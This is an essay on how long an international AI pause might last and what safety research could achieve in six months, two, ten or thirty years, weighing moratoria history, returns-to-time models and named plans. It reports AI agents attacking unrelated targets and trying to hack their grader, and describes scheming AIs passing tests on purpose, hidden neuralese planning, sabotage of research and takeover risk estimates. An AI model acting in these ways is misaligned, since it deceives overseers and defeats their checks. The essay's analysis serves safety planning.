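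A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario raised a related problem. If researchers discovered a way to build superintelligence with very little compute, and both governments knew about it, each could run the system without the other noticing. The agreement would then last only if both governments feared misaligned AI enough to hold back without monitoring.

The AI Futures Project proposes to deter a breakdown with "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to the countries' stocks of chips. One critic objects that the plan offers no real procedure for settling disputes, beyond the two countries' leaders bargaining and threatening each other. A country may hesitate to sign if it could lose many of its chips when bargaining fails.

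Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the two governments could agree on how to share the gains. Washington is likely to reject Plan A's terms, which give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Gan's results imply that if China did catch up during the slowdown, each country would have less time to respond to cheating by the other. The concession that persuades China to join could therefore make the agreement harder to keep.

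Pressure could also come from investors. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, a LessWrong post by an investor, models a two-year international pause from 2028. In the central case, the S&P 500 index of American shares falls by 27.8% at once and is still 17.6% down a year later. The investor expects this to create moderate political pressure to weaken the pause, and voters' fear of losing their jobs to create pressure against weakening it. The pause's length makes little difference to the initial fall, which is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. If that is right, share prices may be a bigger obstacle to starting a pause than to extending one. The investor admits that many of the assumptions are fairly arbitrary.

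### What could make a slowdown last

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that governments might find a pause hard to end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed, predictable end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He used "advanced AI" to mean systems that can cheaply automate nearly all human intellectual labour.

Barnett described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban the technology outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a permanent phase-out, and its last reactors closed in 2023. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, but he noted that the country's nuclear capacity had barely changed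 since 1990.

Barnett expected a temporary pause on AI to be extended by default because nobody can prove that a new system is safe. An AI might hide its intentions, and he doubted that companies could meet a strict standard of proof within decades. People who wanted to protect jobs or disliked change might also support an extension. Governments would be afraid to lift the pause because the compute overhang could make capabilities jump almost overnight. Growing compute could therefore lengthen a pause, but it could also shorten one by making secret cheating more attractive.

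Barnett's estimate is the chance that long restrictions happen at all, not the chance that a pause will last ten years once it has begun. Suppose his true figure is 25%, and that governments have a 50% chance of imposing any serious slowdown. Then a slowdown that began would have a 50% chance of becoming a long one.

Barnett opposed an indefinite pause, partly because he thought it would be hard to maintain. Any country that abandoned the pause could become enormously rich, and training would keep getting cheaper. Even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress in hardware might cancel the increase within a decade. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

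A long pause becomes less likely, however, if it requires a police state. One commenter replied that people and governments would almost certainly rather end the pause than live under one. Another expected AI capabilities to spread to the countries with the weakest rules until other governments felt they had to resume development. Barnett answered that he had called an indefinite pause plausible, not very likely. He also conceded that a lasting taboo on AI seemed improbable without a world government, because AI promises larger and earlier profits than cloning and anyone can copy it once it exists.

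Others deny that a long pause needs a police state. Nuclear power stagnated in the United States for decades under ordinary regulation, while the rest of the economy grew. A few companies control key stages of chip production, so governments would have few businesses to watch. Progress in algorithms would also slow once investors and researchers moved to other fields. These are good arguments that governments could hold AI back for a few decades without a police state. They are weaker evidence that governments would choose to, because other sources of electricity can replace nuclear power, but advanced AI might have no substitute.

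### Would a later slowdown last longer?

Supporters of delaying a pause argue that political will grows as the dangers become visible. A serious accident caused by a model would persuade more people than the risk of one, so governments could sustain a later pause for longer.

The objection is that waiting also becomes more expensive. If the next improvement in AI could automate another few per cent of a country's economy, even a month's delay would be a large loss, and rivals would compete harder. How long a slowdown lasts depends on how the perceived danger compares with the perceived cost, and both could rise. Supporters reply that fear tends to influence policy more than lost growth does, as it did during the COVID lockdowns. They worry more that governments will come to see powerful AI as essential to national security.

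The events of 2026 support both sides. The July breakout at OpenAI helped persuade Amodei to ask for a slowdown, but Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, reportedly because of competition and investors. Public concern might also fade during a pause, because companies would stop producing the new models that alarmed people.

### Past moratoria and published forecasts

Three well-known moratoria on research or testing lasted between seven months and a little over three years.

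| Moratorium | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | February 1975 | 7 months |
| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests | November 1958 | September 1961 | 34 months |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous | October 2014 | December 2017 | 38 months |

The three moratoria lasted about 2.2 years on average, but three cases can't establish much. Even if they were a fair sample of moratoria with the same constant chance of ending at any time, the 95% confidence interval for the true mean would run from about 11 months to more than ten years.

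The three moratoria are not a fair sample either, because all of them have ended. That leaves out moratoria that are still running, such as those on human cloning. Adding one that had lasted 25 years so far would raise the average to almost eight years, and the true average would be higher because that moratorium would not be over. The classification is also open to dispute. Barnett lists the nuclear test moratorium among those that became indefinite bans, since a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963, but the moratorium itself had collapsed in 1961. None of the three held back an industry as valuable as AI.

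Forecasters do not appear to have published probabilities for how long an AI pause might last. Metaculus' *Labs pausing large training runs* (2024) asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause on large training runs before 2026, and its forecasters at one point put the chance at 2.5%. A pause of any length would count, according to the question's terms as repeated in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*.

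*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* comes closer, attributing to the AI Futures Project the view that a complete, permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades. That range is too wide to give an expected duration, since it covers both a three-year pause and a thirty-year one.

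## Does twice the time give twice the research value?

Doubling the length of a pause rarely doubles its value to safety researchers, so even a perfect forecast of how long a pause will last would not show how much it helps them. In some research, each extra year adds less than the one before. Other research yields nothing until it is finished, so extending a pause from five years to ten could turn a failure into a success.

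The table gives three simple shapes the returns to time could take. *S(t)* is the chance that researchers have a usable result after *t* years of work.

| Shape | Formula | Research it might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | *S(t)* = ln(*t*/*a*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*), for *t* between *a* and *b* | The search for a training method that could take anything from *a* to *b* years to find |
| Threshold | *S(t)* = 0 before year *T*, and 1 from then on | A theory or proof that nobody can use until it is complete |
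| S-curve | *S(t)* = *t*^*k* ÷ (*t*^*k* + *h*^*k*), with *k* above 1 | A new field that must first build tools and train people |

In the S-curve, the chance of success reaches one half after *h* years, and a higher *k* makes the curve steeper. If researchers would have three years anyway, a pause that gives them *d* more years raises their chance of success by *S*(3 + *d*) − *S*(3). The examples below assume no catch-up after the pause, so a pause of *d* years gives researchers *d* more years.

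### Why ignorance implies diminishing returns

Nobody knows whether it would take three years or fifty to learn how to align superintelligence. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models this kind of uncertainty by assuming that a problem has a fixed difficulty *D*. Researchers solve the problem once they have put in *D* years of work, and their work yields nothing before then. If they knew *D*, their chance of success would jump from zero to 100% at *D* years. Since they don't, they can only assign a probability to each possible difficulty, so their chance of success rises gradually with more years of work.

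Someone who doesn't know even the rough scale of *D* might give it a log-uniform distribution, which makes it as likely to lie between one and two years as between two and four, or between four and eight. If *D* lies between *a* and *b*, the chance that *t* years are enough is ln(*t*/*a*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*), the formula in the table. Every doubling of the total time adds the same amount to the chance of success. An extra year adds about 1 ÷ (*t* × ln(*b*/*a*)), so it is worth half as much after ten years of work as after five.

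Suppose the time the present workforce would need to solve a problem is log-uniformly distributed between one and 100 years. Researchers then have a 24% chance of solving it in the three years they have without a pause, and a pause of *d* years adds ln((3 + *d*)/3) ÷ ln(100) to that chance.

| Length of pause | Added chance of success (percentage points) | Average gain per year of pause |
|---|---|---|
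| 6 months | 3 | 6.7 |
| 2 years | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 years | 32 | 3.2 |
| 30 years | 52 | 1.7 |

The 30-year pause is 15 times as long as the two-year pause but adds less than five times as many points. The first extra year adds 6.2 points, and the thirtieth adds 0.7.

These are the odds before any work begins. If the first three years pass without a solution, researchers have learned that the problem is not one of the easy ones, and the chance that a ten-year pause would be enough is 42%.

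A range of one to 100 years is arguably too narrow given how little we know. The Global Priorities Project suggests, as an example of deep uncertainty, that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability, whereas here the range from one to ten years holds 50%. Widening the limits to between five weeks and 1,000 years would halve every gain in the table, but the gain per year would still fall in the same way over time. Under a Pareto distribution, another common way to model ignorance, the chance of success from an extra year is also proportional to 1/*t*. If the problem might be impossible, every gain has to be multiplied by the chance that it isn't.

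A field with many separate problems can show the same pattern, as Owen Cotton-Barratt explains in *Areas of endeavour*. Suppose the problems range from very easy to very hard, with similar numbers at each tenfold step in difficulty, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest first, each new batch takes ten times as much work as the last and brings the same benefit. This could describe finding and fixing a model's known failures. If so, a short pause would be enough to deal with the easy ones.

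Returns are only approximately logarithmic. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, researchers work on 100 equally valuable problems at once, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were exactly logarithmic, doubling the total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 would halve the value of an extra unit, but here that value falls by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

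### Thresholds and slow starts

The diminishing curve depends on the possibility that the problem is easy. If researchers know that part of the work will take a long time, short pauses lose most of their value. Suppose the researchers in the example above will need another five years to build and test whatever they discover. They then have no chance of finishing in three years, even with a two-year pause added. A ten-year pause raises their chance to 45%.

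In the extreme case, a project is certain to need eight extra years. A pause of six months or two years gains it nothing, an eight-year pause lets it finish, and any further years add nothing. The project may look nearly complete long before then. The Global Priorities Project warns that one sub-question may account for almost all of a problem's difficulty, so researchers who have answered nine questions out of ten may still have most of the work left.

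With an S-curve, the value of an extra year first rises and then falls. Take a field that has an even chance of success after ten years (*h* = 10) and a fairly steep curve (*k* = 4). If the field would have three years without a pause, a two-year pause adds 5 percentage points to its chance of success, a ten-year pause adds 73 and a 30-year pause adds 98. The ten-year pause has the highest gain per year of the three, at about 7 points. Cotton-Barratt notes that logarithmic returns are a poor approximation near the beginning or end of a field. If alignment is still near its beginning, an S-curve may fit it better.

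### What an uncertain length does to each curve

A pause that is certain to last five years has the same expected duration as one that has an even chance of collapsing at once or lasting ten years.

| Research | Gain from a certain five years | Gain from an even chance of none or ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform difficulty, 1–100 years | 21 points | 16 points |
| Threshold at eight extra years | 0 points | 50 points |
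| S-curve with *h* = 10 and *k* = 4 | 28 points | 37 points |

The log-uniform project does worse under the gamble because the researchers risk losing the first five extra years, which add 21 points, to gain the next five, which add only 11. The threshold project needs the later years, so a coin toss that might provide them is better than definitely stopping too soon.

The average length of a pause is therefore not enough to determine which research gains from it. Uncertainty about the length also doesn't always help threshold projects. A project that needed only four extra years would do better with the certain five-year pause.

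Researchers usually have to choose their projects before they know how much time they will get. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that under diminishing returns they should give extra weight to the chance that time is short. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on its safety, so each person's contribution counts for more. Suppose a long pause is five times as likely as a short one but would allow ten times as much work in total. An hour spent preparing for the short pause is then worth twice as much as one spent preparing for the long pause.

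This advice fails if researchers couldn't finish anything useful in a short pause. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* points out that if no approach can reduce the risk soon, long projects are the better choice even if they will probably never be finished. So people who expect a pause of the same length may still choose different research because they disagree about whether any quick approach could work.

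### Can more researchers replace extra years?

The calculations so far assume that the number of researchers stays constant. If ten people could do in one year what one person does in ten years, governments could hire more researchers instead of slowing AI development.

Nate Soares argues that adding researchers can't make up for a lack of serial time in some of the most important work. In *A note about differential technological development*, he doubts that anyone could produce something like Einstein's general relativity without withdrawing for several years to rebuild the basic concepts. If alignment theory has to wait for three new generations of researchers, one after another, he expects five years would hardly be enough, however many people joined.

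His examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics. One commenter on the essay objects that almost no other human work is so serial, and that engineering is much easier to divide, as the rapid technological progress of wartime suggests. Another replies that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, but that many engineers could help build a solution once researchers have worked out what it would involve. On this view, hiring could shorten the later stages more than the first.

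Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), is less sure that serial work needs so long. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, he writes that this is the effect of timing he is least certain about, out of those he considers. The examples he knows from business involve delays of a couple of years at most. But companies mostly manage projects they already know how to do, so these examples may be a poor guide to a new science.

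More people can also help by trying different approaches, even if nobody can speed up any one of them. Suppose the time an approach takes is log-uniformly distributed between one and 100 years, which gives one team a 24% chance of success in three years. If five teams try five approaches whose difficulties are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is 1 − (1 − 0.239)⁵, or about 74%. A single team working on one approach would need about 31 years for the same chance. The benefit shrinks if the approaches share an obstacle, and it disappears if every approach needs more time than the teams have.

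If the workforce keeps growing, twice the time could give twice the value. In a second version of his 2015 model, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the total work done on a problem grows exponentially. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of that work, so it rises linearly over time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which includes many people who work on AI risk, at 10–25% a year. If total work on the one-to-100-year problem grew at those rates, each extra year would add between 2 and 5 percentage points, and a ten-year pause would add five times as much as a two-year one. This holds only if the growth continues and extra people can replace extra years. Cotton-Barratt thinks the assumption of steady growth is probably unrealistic.

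AIs that do research could increase the workforce much faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that once AI matches human researchers, a little over a year of progress in hardware and software would be enough to run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost. But a pause would stop much of that progress, so the number of AI researchers might grow more slowly when safety researchers had the most time to use them.

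There is also a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes two reasons for this in AI research. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, even with extra chips. Researchers also have to combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work. This coordination may be easier for AI agents than for people, because each new copy can start with the same knowledge as the others. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but not to remove the limit.

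Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 were asked to improve a method for using a weak AI model to train a stronger one. In seven days, two people closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The nine copies closed 97% in five more days, with 800 hours of research in total. When Anthropic did not give the copies different starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

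That is strong evidence that AI can speed up research that has a clear numerical score, but weaker evidence about the research Soares has in mind. Anthropic chose the problem because it was unusually easy to automate, and says that alignment often involves "fuzzier" problems whose solutions are harder to check. The best method also brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models.

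AI could also save time by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Better taste lets researchers make more progress with the same computing power. If it also spares them some failed attempts, they would need fewer rounds of experiments, which would shorten even serial work. But *TasteVal* concerns research that makes AI more capable, and good taste in that field may not carry over to alignment theory.

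### What a long project can achieve in a short pause

A project that needs eight extra years may still benefit from two. Its researchers might produce a tool that others can use, or discover that their approach does not work. But after two years without success, they may still not know whether to abandon the project. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models a researcher who knows neither how good an approach is nor how hard the problem is. When the work fails, the approach may be bad, or it may be good and need more time.

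The project can also train people and attract others to the field. Ord argues that this kind of work is most valuable early, because its benefits accumulate. An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. Research on a specific danger is often better done late, because people working long before the danger arises may study the wrong problem, or do slowly what later tools would make easy. He thinks it plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or on choosing a better direction is worth ten times as much.

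Ord was writing in 2014, when surveys of experts suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. A short pause leaves the field much less time to grow. A field growing at 25% a year takes about three years to double and grows by only 12% in six months. By Ord's reasoning, a six-month pause just before dangerous AI arrives is better spent working on the danger itself than recruiting.

Researchers might also hand an unfinished project to AI. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete line of work can help people direct future AIs that do research. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment of what to study. If so, it would be reasonable to work on problems that humans would need decades to solve.

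The extra human years may save little time, however. Suppose a project needs 11 years of human work, and people have three years before they hand it over to AI researchers who work ten times as fast. The AI researchers would finish the remaining eight years' work in about ten months. A two-year pause before the handover would leave them six years' work, which would take about seven months. The pause would therefore save them less than three months. Those two years would be worth much more if people used them to find out that the AI researchers should work on something else.

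Commenters on the argument raise other difficulties. AI companies control most of the computing power and may not spend it on an agenda their leaders do not respect. A flawed theory might send the AI researchers in the wrong direction. People would also have to trust the AI's work on whether they can trust AI. One commenter guesses that a short deadline still makes long projects about ten times less useful, partly because the same researchers could instead work on the safety of existing models.

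Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran an experiment that bears on the handover. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for reducing problems such as deception and flattery in small AI models. They gave each idea to a team of AI agents as a starting point and let other teams choose their own. Both groups did about equally well. AI agents working on their own took an average of 6.4 hours to outperform the best human idea for each problem.

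This counts against the view that AI needs people to set its direction, at least where benchmarks can measure success. It doesn't show that earlier human research was useless, because both groups of agents began by reading the existing literature. People also spent at most eight hours on their ideas and couldn't improve them after seeing results, so a theory that researchers had developed for five years might be a better guide.

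### The missing measurements

Nobody appears to have measured any of these curves for alignment. The available numbers are guesses that vary widely. For his 2015 model, Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how many times as much total work would go into AI safety if AI came in 20 to 70 years instead of within 20. Their five answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. He found that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the model's conclusion about which case to prepare for.

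A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* gives a rare estimate of the value of extra time. They consider the period from when people roughly understand how to build human-level AI to when AI becomes strongly superintelligent, and guess that each doubling of it is worth 0.5–1% of the value of humanity's future. Equal value per doubling is again a logarithmic curve, but the commenter gives no data to support it.

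Experiments could answer part of this question. Trammell says that how fast the limit on parallel research rises has "barely been studied", and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. Researchers could see when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. The period needs to be fixed because research also slows down as the easy discoveries run out, and a longer experiment would mix the two effects. Trammell's example is making the training of a small language model more efficient. Alignment theory has no comparable measure of progress, so it would be much harder to test this way.

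## What could safety researchers do with six months, two years, ten years or thirty?

Safety researchers who expect only months would mostly fix known problems and test models. With two years, some hope to build AIs that match human experts and are honest in every test. Those who want ten years would have such AIs work out how to align superintelligence. Many who want thirty think the problem needs a new theory or smarter researchers.

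| Extra time | What its advocates hope to finish | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | Security fixes, better tests, perhaps a rushed handover of safety research to AIs | High confidence that those AIs are aligned |
| Two years | Expert-level AIs that are honest in tests | Alignment that lasts in new situations and in later AIs |
| Ten years | A robust way to align superintelligence, found mostly by AIs | Possibly everything, if the AIs only seemed honest |
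| Thirty years | A theory of how minds pursue goals, or the first genetically enhanced researchers | Possibly the work of building an aligned AI |

These are hopes and informed guesses, since nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence.

### Six months

Six months is long enough for work that people already know how to do. Companies could fix security issues, as Anthropic's staff did while the company delayed a training run, and clean up their training data. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gives the example of coding exercises that a model can complete only by cheating. Training on them rewards cheating. Companies already look for such exercises and remove or repair them, but Kokotajlo thinks they would do this much more thoroughly if they weren't racing.

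The alignment roadmap behind *AI 2040* is a more ambitious plan for a short slowdown. The main scenario lasts ten years, but the AI Futures Project wrote the roadmap for a company that has much less time and whose leaders are willing to spend months of their lead on safety. The roadmap is a very rough draft with four phases.

| Phase | When it begins | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Researchers prepare while models are too weak to pose major existential risks or transform safety research |
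| Mitigation and elicitation | AI makes the labour in AI research about three times as productive | Researchers guard against dangerous behaviour and get as much safety research as they can from the AIs |
| Pause | AIs are capable enough to automate both AI research and safety research | The company stops making its AIs more capable in general and works on making them trustworthy |
| After the handoff | The company judges the AIs trustworthy enough | The AIs take over the management of AI development |

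The company pauses late because more capable AIs can do more safety research per month. It tries to keep part of its lead for the last phase, so the AIs have time to proceed carefully.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a handoff as AIs doing nearly all the work of developing and aligning their successors, dealing with outside threats and making the strategic decisions. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to reduce risks from misaligned AI, recommends handing off to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the minimum needed.

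Before the handoff, researchers need to know whether the AIs are both aligned and good at research whose results are hard to check, such as philosophy and much of AI safety. Under the roadmap, they would build tests of how the AIs behave, train the AIs on some of them and hold back the rest. If the AIs also improve on the held-back tests, the training has probably taught them something general.

A scheming AI, one that secretly works against its developers while appearing cooperative, could pass all of these tests on purpose, so researchers would study scheming separately. They could try to catch AIs that scheme of their own accord, or train models to imitate scheming and see which remedies work. Those remedies may not work on real scheming if the imitation is too different from it.

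Even if everything goes to plan, the company hands over control without strong evidence that this is safe. The AIs must then find a way to align superintelligence that is not too burdensome for rivals to adopt. If they can't, they must stay ahead of the rivals or stop them through regulation or sabotage. The roadmap says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. It is a plan for making the best of too little time, so it is not evidence that a few months would be enough.

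Kokotajlo thinks they probably would not be. An AI that knows it is misaligned could hide this until it no longer needs to, so researchers might not discover their mistakes in time to correct them. He also expects that companies will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess and perhaps restart training with a different design, and these delays add up.

Safe designs may also take longer to develop. Current models do much of their reasoning in written text, which people can read. A model could instead pass its internal representations directly from one step to the next, a method called neuralese, but this would make it much easier for the model to plan something without anyone noticing. If neuralese were five times as efficient, a company that refused to use it would need more computing power or more time to reach the same capabilities.

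### Two years

Amodei's case for an extra year or two depends on today's models being an "almost endless gold mine" for researchers. The July breakout at OpenAI is an example of what they could study. Amodei says the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents.

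When a model behaves badly, researchers can learn from the failure by changing how they train the model and checking whether the behaviour goes away. Amodei wants outside evaluators to examine companies' training processes as well as their finished models. This could help the evaluators find where bad behaviour comes from.

The incidents are good evidence that researchers now have something useful to study. They are weaker evidence that two years would be enough, because fixing a known failure is easier than ruling out a hidden one in a more capable model.

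Kokotajlo is optimistic that in a couple of years researchers could produce AIs that match the best human experts and are "non-robustly" aligned. Such an AI would have a concept of honesty much like a person's and would use it to decide what to do. Researchers using interpretability tools would find no sign that it was plotting. They would also understand how it became honest. Kokotajlo imagines textbooks that explain which part of training taught the AI what honesty is and which part made it act on that concept.

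To get there, researchers would do what Kokotajlo calls ordinary science. They would repeatedly change the training environments and observe the effect on the AIs, while improving their tools for reading the AIs' thoughts. They could also redesign the AIs to rely more on written reasoning.

His estimate assumes huge investment, the freedom to change designs and retrain, and a strong monitoring system already in place, conditions that a two-year pause might not provide. In *AI 2040*, researchers reach this stage in the mid-2030s, several years after the slowdown begins. A two-year pause with today's models and budgets would probably achieve less.

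A model's alignment could also fail later. A neural network that has always been honest might behave differently in a situation that nobody could test, or make a mistake when it designs its successor. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, still describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". We therefore can't tell from the good behaviour of today's models whether the remaining work will take two years or thirty.

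### Ten years

Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. Plan A therefore uses the first part of the decade to produce expert-level AIs that are honestly trying to help. Governments then halt AI progress at that level, and companies run huge numbers of these AIs. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion of them, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve the rest of the problem in a few years.

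AIs that think this fast could shorten even serial research. At 100 times human speed, one of the 25-year strands in Soares's example would take three months. If a tenth of the work still had to happen at its normal pace, because it involved experiments or people checking the results, the strand would take about 2.7 years, and 2.5 of those would go to that tenth.

The AI researchers would look for a form of alignment that people could rely on in untested situations. They might develop new mathematics to prove that an AI will behave as intended, or design AIs that are transparent from the start and only partly neural networks. They would also need a reason to trust the next AIs. Kokotajlo describes a chain in which people trust one generation of AIs enough to let it design a better one, which then designs another.

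Much of this work would have no clear numerical score, unlike Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude. Even when a computer can verify a proof, it can't easily check whether the theorem captures what people mean by honesty.

Answering that second kind of question may require philosophical skill, which capable AIs might lack. In the discussion of Plan A, one of its authors agreed that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very hard and may not happen by default. The AI Futures Project mostly hopes that many people will make progress on this during years of working with roughly human-level AIs.

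According to Kokotajlo, MIRI's researchers expect the plan to fail earlier because they think the people in charge would approve AIs that only seemed aligned. The billion AI researchers could then sabotage the work, and more years would not help. The later part of the decade is therefore valuable only if the earlier part succeeds.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. He also accepts that a robust solution may not exist. Plan A's ten-year halt is based on a guess at how long the work would take, and governments could extend it if nobody had found such a solution by then.

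### Thirty years

Some researchers think nobody should build superintelligence without a mathematical theory of agency. Such a theory would explain what it means for a system to have goals, and when a system would keep its goals as it learns, changes itself or builds a successor. These researchers don't think tests can replace the theory, because no test can safely reproduce a situation in which an AI has the power to take over.

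None of them appears to have published a schedule for completing the theory. The closest estimates are Yudkowsky's 30 years or more, which covers alignment as a whole, and Soares's worst case of several generations of researchers.

A commenter on Plan A who supports the work of MIRI and of the independent researchers John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes expects that this work won't benefit from large amounts of computing power for "a few more decades" but will then need it. If that is right, a thirty-year pause might give these researchers time to complete much of the theory but not to build anything with it. Another commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, in which case even thirty years could be far too short.

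Others would use the time to make people more intelligent, so that better researchers could take over the problem. The table shows how long different methods might take, according to participants in the same discussion and, for brain emulation, the alignment roadmap.

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Germline engineering, which changes the genes that children inherit | Quite likely to work within a couple of decades |
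| Enhancing adults' intelligence | No date, but much harder than germline engineering |
| Raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations (45 IQ points) | At least 40 years or so, and probably more than 60 |
| Whole brain emulation, which copies a human mind into a computer | 3–5 years after powerful AIs become available, with a huge effort |

The first two estimates come from a researcher who is starting an organisation to study adult enhancement, and so has reason to be hopeful about it. The researcher now calls an earlier proposal for editing adults' genes "very overly optimistic", because it would need breakthroughs in editing genes and delivering the edits to the brain. Another participant points out that an adult brain has already lost many of its long-range connections and fixed others in place, so changing its genes may have little effect.

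One supporter of germline engineering thinks it is very likely to raise IQ by two standard deviations (30 points) in a single generation, and fairly likely to raise it by three to six. The main uncertainty is whether the benefits of many separate genetic changes keep adding up at such extremes.

But the children would still have to grow up before they could do research. If the technology works 10 years into a pause, the first of them turn 20 around year 30, or around year 40 if it takes 20 years. A 30-year pause could therefore end before any enhanced person has done alignment research.

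It is also uncertain whether more intelligent people would make AI safer. One of Plan A's authors points out that many people now racing to build superintelligence are highly intelligent, and that enhanced people might race faster. The supporter replies that most enhanced people would probably see the danger and want to stop the others, and that a world whose people were three standard deviations less intelligent would never have noticed it.

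The roadmap gives its estimate for brain emulation with very low confidence. The estimate assumes huge amounts of AI labour and possibly trillions of dollars. Brain emulation also requires powerful AIs that people can control, so a pause that stopped AI at its present level might rule it out.

### Greenblatt's estimates of risk

Greenblatt's five plans, from October 2025, are a rare attempt to attach numbers to both the time available and the risk.

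| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | How the time would be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | Extensive investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company is willing to use its lead | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff to AIs |
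| D | Very little support within the company | No stated figure | A small team with limited compute gets what safety research it can from AIs and prepares a handoff |
| E | Almost none | No stated figure | Almost no dedicated safety work, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which provides ten extra years, and 75% under Plan E. If Plan E provides no extra time, the ten years reduce the risk by 68 percentage points, or an average of 6.8 points a year.

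The average doesn't show what any particular year is worth, because the risk could fall from 75% to 7% in different ways. If each year removed the same proportion of the remaining risk, the first year would reduce it by about 16 percentage points, the second by 12 or 13 and the tenth by about two. If researchers instead needed several years to produce anything usable, most of the reduction would come late.

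Besides allowing more time, Plan A includes cooperation between governments and a large safety effort, both of which Plan E lacks. If companies neglected safety for ten years, the risk would not fall to 7%, so 6.8 points a year probably overstates the effect of time alone.

These figures are one researcher's judgments. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk for the similar plan in *AI 2040*, about twice Greenblatt's 7%, but Kokotajlo's estimate covers any total catastrophe and Greenblatt's covers only AI takeover.

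Given how likely each plan is, Greenblatt thinks most effort should go to Plans C and D rather than Plan A. In Plans C and D, the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

### Can good management replace extra years?

Some people who work on AI safety think how well a pause is managed matters more than how long it lasts. One would prefer a one-year pause under an experienced safety researcher to a three-year pause under the average head of an AI company. The argument applies to a late pause, when AIs can do most of the safety research. Progress then depends on which AIs the managers are willing to risk using and how well people understand the results.

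On this view, good management could make safety research more than ten times as fast, although that figure is a guess. Managers would have to choose AIs that are capable but still safe to use, interpret ambiguous evidence about them, and improve the AI skills that help safety research without adding much danger. Making a pause ten times as long, by contrast, would take immense diplomacy and political will.

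The same argument includes invented figures for how speed and risk might rise together. The last two columns of the table apply these figures to a project that would take people 40 years without AI.

| AI in use | Speed of research | Existential risk per year | Time to finish | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least capable | 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
| More capable | 20 times | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
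| Most capable | 40 times | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

In a one-year pause, managers could finish only by using the most dangerous AI. In a four-year pause, they could use the safest one, which would cut the risk by more than four-fifths. On these numbers, extra time is valuable even under excellent management.

Critics reply that some work needs years however well it is managed. No manager can make enhanced children grow up faster, and people may need a long time to understand a new theory well enough to trust it. Suppose a project consists of ten years of work that good management could speed up tenfold and five years of work that it couldn't speed up. The project would take six years instead of 15, and even better management couldn't bring it below five.

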